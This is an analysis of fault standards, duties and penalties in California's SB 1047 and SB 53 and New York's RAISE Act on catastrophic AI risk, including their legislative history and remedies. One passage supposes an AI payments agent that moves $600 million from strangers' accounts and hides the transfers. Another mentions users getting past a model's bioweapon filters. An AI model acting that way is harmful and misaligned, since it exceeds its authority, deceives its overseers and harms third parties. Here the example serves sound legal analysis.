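# Fault, care and penalties in the California and New York frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

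## What are these bills, and what kinds of fault can a law require?

Between 2024 and 2026 California and New York wrote three measures on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a ruinous cyberattack. California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) would have required developers to take reasonable care against such harm and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which followed the veto of SB 1047, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, keep to it and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) was originally close to SB 1047, but amendments brought it close to SB 53. The industry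 calls the most capable models "frontier" models, and the usual legal test is whether training the model took more than 10^26 computing operations.

The bills cover much the same disasters, but they differ in what a developer must have done wrong before anyone can sue it, who can sue, and what the court can order.

### The order of events

- **28 and 29 August 2024.** The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it the next day by 30 to 9.
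- **29 September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- **12 June 2025.** Both houses of the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act.
- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **19 December 2025.** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act.
- **27 March 2026.** Hochul signed the bill that rewrote it, S. 8828.
- **1 January 2027.** The rewritten RAISE Act takes effect.

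Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an entry in a legislation tracker, lists the votes on SB 1047 and Newsom's veto. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. He had asked a group of academics to study the matter, and SB 53 builds on their recommendations, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

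The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presented the December signing of the RAISE Act as a finished victory, but Governor Hochul had signed on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Under this New York practice, called the chapter amendment, a governor agrees to sign a bill she might otherwise veto if lawmakers promptly change it as she asks. The changes Hochul required kept the law from going substantively further than SB 53, the New York Law Journal (2025) reported. She later signed the amendment, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported. The RAISE name therefore covers two considerably different texts. The legislature first passed the June 2025 RAISE text, but developers will have to obey the amended RAISE Act. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce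 the amended Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Six degrees of fault

A fault standard is what someone must show about a defendant's care or state of mind before the law holds the defendant responsible. The standards range from requiring no proof of fault to requiring proof of deliberate harm. To illustrate, suppose part of the roof of a hardware shop falls on a customer, and the shopkeeper is the defendant.

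Under strict liability, or liability without fault, a shopkeeper who had the roof surveyed every spring would still have to pay for harm caused by a hidden flaw in a beam that no surveyor could have found. In a civil suit, strict liability allows a court to hold a defendant liable without proof of negligence or ill intent, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). New York's criminal code similarly defines a strict liability offense as one that needs no culpable mental state, in the section reproduced in Casemine's *N.Y. Penal Law § 15.10*. Courts keep strict liability for particular fields, such as defective products, and a real shopkeeper would normally be liable for the roof only if careless.

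Negligence is the legal term for carelessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent*, one of the state's standard jury instructions, defines ordinary negligence as a failure to use reasonable care to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm. Suppose nobody had looked at the shopkeeper's roof for ten years. The shopkeeper is negligent if a reasonably careful owner would have had it checked, even if the shopkeeper sincerely thought it was sound.

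California courts also require care in proportion to the apparent risk, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025). A heavy roof over a crowded aisle, for example, needs more inspection than a garden shed. For a technology whose worst case is mass death, "reasonable care" may therefore require more than it sounds, but a developer cannot tell from the phrase beforehand how much testing is enough.

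Gross negligence, in the same instruction, means taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of what a reasonably careful person would do. The shopkeeper might be grossly negligent if he bolted a two-tonne air conditioner to the roof without reading the roof maker's instructions, which forbid any load. California courts have accepted an extreme departure from a manufacturer's safety directions, or from an industry standard, as possible evidence of gross negligence. Failing to guard against a dangerous condition, or to warn of it, is typically not enough on its own. Gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence in degree, and California recognizes no separate claim for it unless a statute creates one. The distinction matters under some statutes and contracts. Nurses who give emergency care in good faith, for example, are immune from suit unless they were grossly negligent, and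 a waiver signed at a gym can excuse the gym's ordinary negligence but not its gross negligence.

Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. The shopkeeper would be reckless if an inspector had warned that the roof would very probably come down and ordered that side of the shop closed, but the shopkeeper kept it open through the Christmas trade. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025), which covers elder-abuse cases, a reckless defendant knew that harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarded the risk. New York's criminal definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 15.05*, requires a lower probability of harm. The person must be aware of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and consciously disregard it, in a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave. A person who fails to perceive the same risk is criminally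 negligent rather than reckless, provided the failure is itself a gross deviation from reasonable care.

Knowledge is one step above recklessness. A shopkeeper who climbs a ladder, sees that the beam has snapped, and opens the doors anyway is certain that the roof is unsound, whereas recklessness involved only a risk that it was. In New York, a person acts knowingly when they are aware that a circumstance exists or that their conduct is of the kind the statute describes. The definition does not cover results, so a shopkeeper who knows about the beam may still hope that nobody gets hurt. Any statute that punishes "knowing" violations therefore raises the question of what the defendant must have known. For example, a developer could know that a sentence in a safety report is false without believing that anyone is in danger.

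The last kind of fault is intent. The shopkeeper has it if he saws through the beam to injure the customer, because the injury is then his "conscious objective", in New York's phrase. In the weapons scenarios behind these bills, the model's user has this kind of intent, and the argument is over what lesser degree of fault should be enough to make the developer liable too.

The New York definitions are criminal law and the frontier AI bills rely on civil suits, so the definitions don't govern the bills and are used here only for their careful wording. Lawyers also use the names inconsistently. AllLaw's *Gross Negligence and Punitive Damages In Personal Injury Cases* gives an example of gross negligence much like the story of the inspector's warning, in which the business knew of the roof's condition and consciously disregarded its customers' safety. Under California's elder-abuse instruction,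 that conduct looks more like recklessness. Nolo's *Gross Negligence Definition* also includes "reckless disregard" in gross negligence. If a statute uses one of these words without defining it, a court must choose among the meanings.

### Being careful and filing papers

A fault standard measures how badly someone fell short of a duty, but it does not define the duty. A town could require shopkeepers to keep their roofs safe. That is a duty about conduct, and whether a shopkeeper met it depends on the roof and the care that went into it. The town could instead require each shopkeeper to post a maintenance plan in the window, follow it, and report any collapse within three days. Those are duties of disclosure, plus a duty to follow the posted plan. Under the second rule, a shopkeeper who posts no plan is in breach even if the roof is perfect, and one with a rotten roof can comply by posting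 an honest plan, following it and reporting any collapse on time.

A duty to keep a promise is a mixed case. It regulates conduct, because the shopkeeper must follow the maintenance plan, but the shopkeeper writes the plan, and one that promises little is easy to follow. How much such a duty achieves depends on what leads people to write good plans, whether that is customers reading them, rivals' plans, or a rule about what a plan must contain.

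SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text centered on a duty about developers' conduct, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mainly require developers to disclose information and keep their promises. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the latter approach, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This argument is persuasive against rules that fix particular tests or safeguards, but weaker against a general duty of care, which prescribes no method and changes with industry practice. The better argument against a duty of care is uncertainty, since a developer may learn only from a court, years later, whether it did enough. It is much easier to prove whether a developer published a document by a given date.

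### What a court can order, and who can ask

In the shop example, the customer sues for the hospital bill and lost wages. These are compensatory damages, which go to the injured person to make good the loss. If the shopkeeper's behavior was sufficiently worse than ordinary carelessness, the jury may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The town might sue over the broken ordinance and collect a civil penalty, which goes to public funds and can be owed even if nobody was hurt. A judge might also issue an injunction closing the shop until a builder has repaired the roof. For AI, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an injunction as an order for a developer to modify or cease its behavior.

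An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state, can sue on the public's behalf without having suffered any injury, while a private plaintiff ordinarily must have been injured. A statute creates a private right of action if it lets private people sue over a breach of the statute itself. Without one, an injured person can still sue under tort law, the ordinary law of civil wrongs, but cannot claim the statute's penalties.

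Both kinds of suit reached OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a single week of October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The states mainly accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. In several of the private suits, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) instead accuses the company of negligence resulting in the death of a 15-year-old and in harm to other people's mental health.

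### What negligence law already requires

None of those families needed a frontier AI statute to sue. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", and it has no exception for software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analyzes a bill to stop defendants from pleading that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It treats as settled that companies already face liability for negligent design, testing or deployment, and says this gives them a financial reason to take precautions. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded in blaming the AI. Air Canada had tried, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

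A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. In AI cases, the existence of that duty is still in dispute. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge held that she had properly alleged a duty of care because releasing the app "created a foreseeable risk of harm", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order. Garcia had also claimed strict liability for a defective product. Character.AI argued that software is not a product, but the judge let that claim proceed too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A ruling at that stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and the parties agreed to settle in January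 2026, so no court decided whether the companies had been careless.

Cases in which a user harms somebody else are harder still. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have prevented the attack. Much of the harm that the frontier bills address is similar, in that a stranger misuses a model and the victims never used it. If courts widely accept OpenAI's argument, ordinary negligence law will be a weak safeguard against such harm.

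A statute can restate the existing duty of care under negligence law, which changes little except perhaps how seriously companies take it. It can also sharpen that duty, by settling in advance that developers owe care to the victims of a user's crime or by naming the precautions that care includes. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* makes roughly this claim for its bill, saying that developers were already liable in tort for failing to take reasonable care and that the bill would have made the obligation clearer. Finally, a statute can add something that negligence law lacks, such as a penalty that can apply before anyone is injured, or a deadline for telling the state about a dangerous incident. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the new duties add to those in other law without replacing them, so a developer that files every report on time can still face a negligence suit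 from someone its model has injured.

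## How careful would SB 1047 have required a developer to be?

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary standard in negligence law. It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with no exception for careful developers, and it is less clear whether this ban required anything more than reasonable care. The final wording is in the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

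### Which models and which disasters

The duties would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing power that would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that number of operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so the duties would have begun with the next generation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the dollar figure. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the August text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then. If so, changing the number of operations could have narrowed the law's coverage but not widened it.

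Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. The drafters evidently wanted the original developer to stay responsible for anything smaller, but the definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies fine-tuned with fewer operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for $50,000 was not a derivative unless they had also combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which came from the bill's sponsors, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Mowshowitz also took cheap fine-tunes to be the original developer's responsibility.

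Cheap fine-tuning can change a model considerably. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate, which is one part in 65 million of the training total. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and it proposed letting the agency adjust the thresholds later. The duty of reasonable care, added in August, addresses this problem better because it does not require a guarantee.

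SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm", a narrow category. It included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone create or use. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. Harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight also counted, as did other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define mass casualties.

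The clause on models acting with limited oversight used a test based on criminal law. The model's conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. If a human had done the same thing, it also had to be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or abetting such a crime. Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's payments moves $600 million out of strangers' accounts and hides the transfers. The clause would cover that loss, because a human who did the same would be guilty of theft, which requires intent. If the agent destroyed the same amount of value through an ordinary programming mistake, the clause would not apply, because an ordinary mistake is not such a crime.

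These fault words described the model's conduct, so nobody had to show that the developer was reckless or grossly negligent. A court would still have had some trouble applying them, because whether a transfer of money is theft or an error depends on the person's intent, and a judge would have had to infer something like intent from what the software did. The April text avoided this difficulty by covering any autonomous conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it, but that included minor offenses that require no fault. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, uses a similar comparison to argue that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong.

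The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. An earlier, broader exclusion covered any harm that would not be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon. The result would still be a critical harm, even though an expert might have found all those papers.

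SB 1047 excluded harms with weak causal links in two ways. If someone combined a covered model with other software, the harm did not count unless the model had contributed materially to what the software could do. Harm also did not count unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. The bill did not define "materially", but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the malicious person could have caused the harm anyway. A developer would not have been responsible for a terrorist attack just because the attacker had used its covered model to correct the spelling in a manifesto.

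### The duties in order

Before training a model, a developer would have needed two safeguards under section 22603. The first was reasonable cybersecurity protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, suited to the risks, including the risk from expert and well-funded attackers. The second was the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Before shutting a model down, the developer would have had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

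The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to include a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications to the model, and describe the conditions for a full shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer otherwise chose the contents, and the bill prescribed no particular test or security measure.

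The developer then had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the protocol every year. It had to publish the protocol, and could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It also had to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk, so following the protocol faithfully did not excuse a gap in it.

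The developer had further duties to meet before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A laboratory would therefore have had to meet them before using an unreleased model to write its own software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model.

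Several of these duties would have applied regardless of how careful the developer was. A developer that departed from its own protocol, or had no means of shutting a model down, would have broken the statute even if it had good reasons. Reasonable care would have been the standard where the developer had to exercise judgment, especially in deciding how thorough the tests and how strong the safeguards needed to be.

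The developer's obligations continued after release. Every year it had to reevaluate its safeguards and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor's report had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any violations, and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and show the attorney general the full version on request. It also had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls.

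The bill would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of a model's first release or outside use, and annually after that. The statement would have had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, and assess both the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol, even if followed, would not prevent them. It could have become important evidence in a later lawsuit. If an officer had written that the safeguards would probably fail against a skilled attacker, the company would have found it hard to argue afterwards that nobody had foreseen the attack.

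### Could a careful developer have broken the ban on release?

Subdivision (c) would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". Unlike the provisions on safeguards and attribution, the subdivision did not mention care.

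Lawmakers deliberately made the ban absolute. The version before the Assembly in early June required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection consulted Merriam-Webster, which associates refraining with resisting a passing impulse, and worried that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release. It substituted an outright prohibition. When the committee analyzed SB 53 in 2025, it said SB 1047 would have imposed the ban in addition to requiring risk assessments and safeguards.

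The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls it a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is nearly circular. Negligence law offers a rough method. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. A $1 million safeguard is worth installing if it removes a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million loss, because PL is then $5 million. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, PL is $500,000 and the safeguard costs more than it saves. For a ban on release, the burden would be everything lost by holding the model back, including whatever its users would have gained from it. SB 1047 did not adopt this formula or set any numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, and P would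 be very hard to estimate for a kind of disaster that has no precedent.

Whether the ban added anything to the duty of reasonable care depends on whose knowledge counts. Lawyers normally judge a risk by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position knew or should have known. If a court had read subdivision (c) that way, a developer who released a model with an unreasonable risk would nearly always have been careless, and the ban would mostly have repeated the other duties. The final wording slightly favors this reading. The June committee's version applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause a critical harm, which could suggest that a dangerous capability was enough. The final version replaced "can" with "will", so the likelihood of an actual disaster matters, and good safeguards reduce that likelihood.

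Even so, the ban could have applied to a developer whose precautions were as good as anyone's. Suppose thorough tests show that a model would really help someone trying to make a bioweapon. The developer installs the best filters available, but a determined user can still get past them in one attempt out of twenty. The developer has arguably taken reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, but subdivision (c) would still have barred it from releasing the model. An ordinary negligence court might reach the same result by treating the release itself as careless, but courts usually examine the precautions a defendant took and seldom rule that a lawful activity should not have gone ahead. The ban would have removed the doubt about whether the release was allowed, which seems to be its most useful contribution.

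Hidden dangers are a harder case. Suppose a developer's tests are excellent and find nothing, but a year later the model turns out to have a lethal capability that no test available at the time could have detected. The words "if there is an unreasonable risk" might refer to the model's actual risk, including any that no one could have detected. On that reading, the developer would have broken the law on the day of release, much as the shopkeeper under strict liability pays for a flaw in the beam that no surveyor could have found. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues for moving the focus of liability from AI systems to the people who build them. Most of section 22603 fits that approach, but a court that read subdivision (c) literally would have moved the focus back to the system.

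A court would probably have rejected the literal reading, since it is odd to call a risk unreasonable when no reasonable person could have known of it. At least one supporter of strict liability did not think the bill imposed it. In a commentary for LawAI on an earlier version of the bill, Gabriel Weil called its rules reasonable but argued that AI companies should also be strictly liable for harm from systems with unpredictable capabilities. He would have had little reason to ask for this if the ban on release already made them strictly liable.

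*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably become strict liability in practice, because AI will underlie practically all economic and social activity and developers could face claims over a very wide range of other people's conduct. This is less convincing against SB 1047 than against tort law in general, because the bill dealt only with enormous harms to which a model had materially contributed. But it has some force in the case of the hidden danger. After an attack that killed a thousand people, a jury might struggle to believe that the risk had looked reasonable beforehand, even if the test results had supported that.

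### What a court would have compared

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation measured up against those of other companies with "comparably powerful" models, whether worse, about the same or better;
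- how well and how thoroughly it had looked into the risks of critical harm, assessed and recorded them, and dealt with them.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". Courts already weigh a range of considerations in negligence cases, according to an article on developers' existing liability in Lawfare, a legal publication. Under the list, a judge would have had to consider the protocol and the testing but could have decided how much weight to give each. A developer with an excellent protocol could still have lost if its engineers had ignored an alarming test result. A developer might also have won despite a mediocre protocol if its actual testing had been superb, although it would still have been in breach if it had not followed the protocol.

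The four considerations applied only to reasonable care. If the state had accused a developer of breaking the ban on release, the developer could not strictly have relied on them, though a court would presumably have admitted the same evidence to show how large the risk had seemed.

The comparison with other developers is the most interesting of the four because frontier AI is a small industry. Suppose four companies train models of similar power, and none spends more than two days testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. If a fifth company also tests for two days, its protocol is comparable to the others, which counts in its favor even if two days is far too short. If it tests for three days, its protocol may count as superior.

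In negligence cases, American courts often look to custom in judging care, but custom does not settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though tugs commonly went without one. Receivers were available and would have brought weather warnings. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them whatever the industry custom. It also argues that the law should hold a professional developer to the standard of a prudent expert. By that standard, the fifth company would need to explain why an expert who understood biological weapons would have stopped after two days.

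The words "not conclusive" left room for this rule, so a lax industry could not have defined reasonable care for itself. Lax practice across the industry could still have made a case harder to win. To prove that a whole industry is careless, a state lawyer needs expert witnesses to say what should have happened, and in a field this small, many of the experts work for the companies in question. The bill gave the lawyer some help by requiring developers to consider industry best practices, which may be well above common practice, and guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable bodies. California's Government Operations Agency was also to issue annual guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, starting by 2027. Developers would not have been bound to follow any of these practices or guidance, but they would have needed a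 reason to ignore them.

The comparison could also have raised standards. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, so an improvement by one company would have made its rivals' protocols look inferior. But some company would have had to improve its protocol first. The bill also did not define "comparably powerful", and the developer of the world's most powerful model might have had nobody to be compared with.

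### How "reasonable care" got into the bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and lawmakers amended it ten times before passing it, according to the dates on the California Legislature's final version. The standard of care changed substantially over those amendments. Suppose a developer is about to train a model larger than any before it and does not know what the model will be able to do.

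By 20 March the bill's central test was what it called a positive safety determination, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning one that somebody could use to cause a critical harm. To make the determination, it also had to rule out the model coming close to such a capability, and to allow for a margin of safety and later modifications. The developer in the example could hardly do this, and the committee thought the same was true of most developers.

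A developer that did not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to meet the bill's other duties, including the shutdown capability and the safety protocol. The demanding phrase was therefore a condition for exemption from those duties. Under the California Legislature's version of 8 April, a developer could also make the determination if it expected the model to be no more capable than one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This option would suit a company catching up with its rivals, but not one at the frontier.

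If a developer could not make the determination, its protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, either the model would have no hazardous capability or the safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm. The developer also could not train the model while an unreasonable risk remained, and had to implement all "covered guidance", which included government guidance, industry best practices and safety standards that experts generally recognized. The Senate Judiciary Committee found the language arguably too vague. It observed that reasonableness was a familiar idea in tort law, but that the word appeared in so many definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret the bill.

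In the 5 June text, the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", for which the developer needed reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This standard was easier to meet than ruling out the possibility of a hazardous capability, but the developer still had to be confident about how the model would turn out.

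The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption in amendments it considered on 18 June. Opponents had complained that developers could not assess a model before it existed, and the committee saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill whose premise was that all very large models are risky. The change would have required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks. The amendments also dropped the bar on training and required developers to consider outside guidance rather than implement it.

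The amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and the Assembly amended the bill on 19 August. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every harm. Mowshowitz described reasonable care as a more relaxed standard and credited the AI company Anthropic with many of the changes.

The two phrases would have required different things. Suppose the developer in the example has trained its model. Its testers have used the best methods available and found nothing dangerous, but the methods are immature and the testers will not vouch for the model. The developer would have trouble complying with the June wording, because its protocol has not provided assurance about the result. It has probably done enough under the August wording, because no reasonable developer could have tested better. The older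 approach remained only in subdivision (c), which still made release depend on the risk the model posed.

The August amendments also gave developers more time to specify their tests. Earlier versions required developers to identify specific tests before training. Calvin noted that testing is often iterative and that a developer may not know in advance which tests it will need. The final bill required a testing procedure before training, and a record of the specific tests and results before release.

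In the March and April texts, a developer that made a positive safety determination had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury. If the determination proved wrong, a developer that had acted in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. In June, the committee removed both rules along with the exemption, but kept the penalty of perjury for the annual certification and for another certification due within 30 days of a model's release.

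Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an officer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. But the officer would still have had to swear, under threat of criminal punishment, to compliance with duties that depended heavily on the word "reasonable". The August amendments renamed the certifications "statements of compliance" and required them to be sent to the attorney general, still signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The amended bill created no criminal liability of its own, but Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover the statements.

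## Who could have sued under SB 1047, when, and for how much?

Section 22606 would have let only California's attorney general sue, with a narrow exception for employees who had reported a danger. The family of someone killed in an attack would have had to rely on ordinary tort law, though Mowshowitz expected the bill to help them. Their lawyers could have compared the developer's conduct with its published protocol.

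The attorney general could have sued over any violation. The remedies would have depended on which duty was broken and by whom, and the largest penalty would also have depended on whether the violation did any damage.

### The percentage penalty

Under the largest penalty, a court could order a developer to pay up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. The calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company that owned its chips could not lower the maximum by arguing that its own training had cost less. For a training run that would have cost $400 million at those prices, the maximum was $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one. The bill did not specify how judges should set a penalty below the maximum.

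In June 2024, the percentages applied to the whole cost of developing the model except labor, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version counted only the cost of computing power, excluding data and all other expenses. This lowered the maximum penalty but made it easier to calculate, since developers already had to estimate their computing costs to learn whether the bill covered their models.

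The ceiling did not depend on how much harm a violation caused, so it would have been the same whether one person was injured or ten thousand were killed. The bill also did not explain how to count violations. A developer that skipped its tests, ignored its protocol and then released a dangerous model might have committed one violation or three. If three, the 30 percent ceiling could have applied within a single lawsuit. The ceiling is also uncertain for a company that had fine-tuned someone else's model. It could have been as low as about $1 million if a court counted only the company's own computing power.

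The attorney general could have claimed this penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or the theft or misappropriation of property, or if it was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The penalty would have been available from 1 January 2026.

None of these harms had a minimum size. Developers had to guard against critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, but a much smaller harm was enough for the penalty. Suppose a developer barely tests whether its model can attack critical infrastructure, and a criminal uses the model to disable one hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The state could have claimed the penalty if it proved that the developer had not taken reasonable care against critical harm and that this failure caused the death. The California Legislature's final text did not require critical harm to occur,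 although Mowshowitz summarized the penalty as one for violations that cause or materially enable it.

The word "theft" may have covered theft of the model itself. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity and a foreign government copied the model, the violation would arguably have caused a theft of property before anyone misused the copy. The bill did not specify whose property had to be stolen.

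"Imminent" is harder to apply, and the bill did not define it. A stolen model in the hands of a group known to be planning an attack would surely qualify. But if a model with weak safeguards had been on sale for a year without incident, its developer could fairly have argued that no disaster was about to happen.

### Acting before anyone suffered harm

The requirement of harm or imminent danger appeared only in the paragraph on the percentage penalty. For any violation, the attorney general could also have sought an injunction, a declaration, monetary damages, punitive damages, legal fees and any other relief the court thought appropriate. A declaration is a formal ruling on the parties' legal position, for instance that a company's protocol does not meet the statute. Damages require a loss, so the absence of the harm requirement mattered mostly for injunctions, declarations and fees. If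 a developer had never published its protocol, a court could have ordered it to publish and to pay the state's legal fees, but could not have imposed the percentage penalty unless the omission had caused harm or an imminent danger.

Under the June version, as the Assembly committee described it, the state could obtain an injunction, damages, a shutdown or the deletion of a model only if there was harm or an imminent risk, but the percentage penalty had no such condition. Anthropic (2024) objected to the penalty in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company complained that the state could demand large sums over a protocol it considered inadequate, when researchers were still working out what an adequate one would contain. Anthropic's own safety policy had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted the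 state to act before a catastrophe only if a developer had failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, had made materially false statements about it, or was creating an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if shortcomings in its protocol had materially contributed to it.

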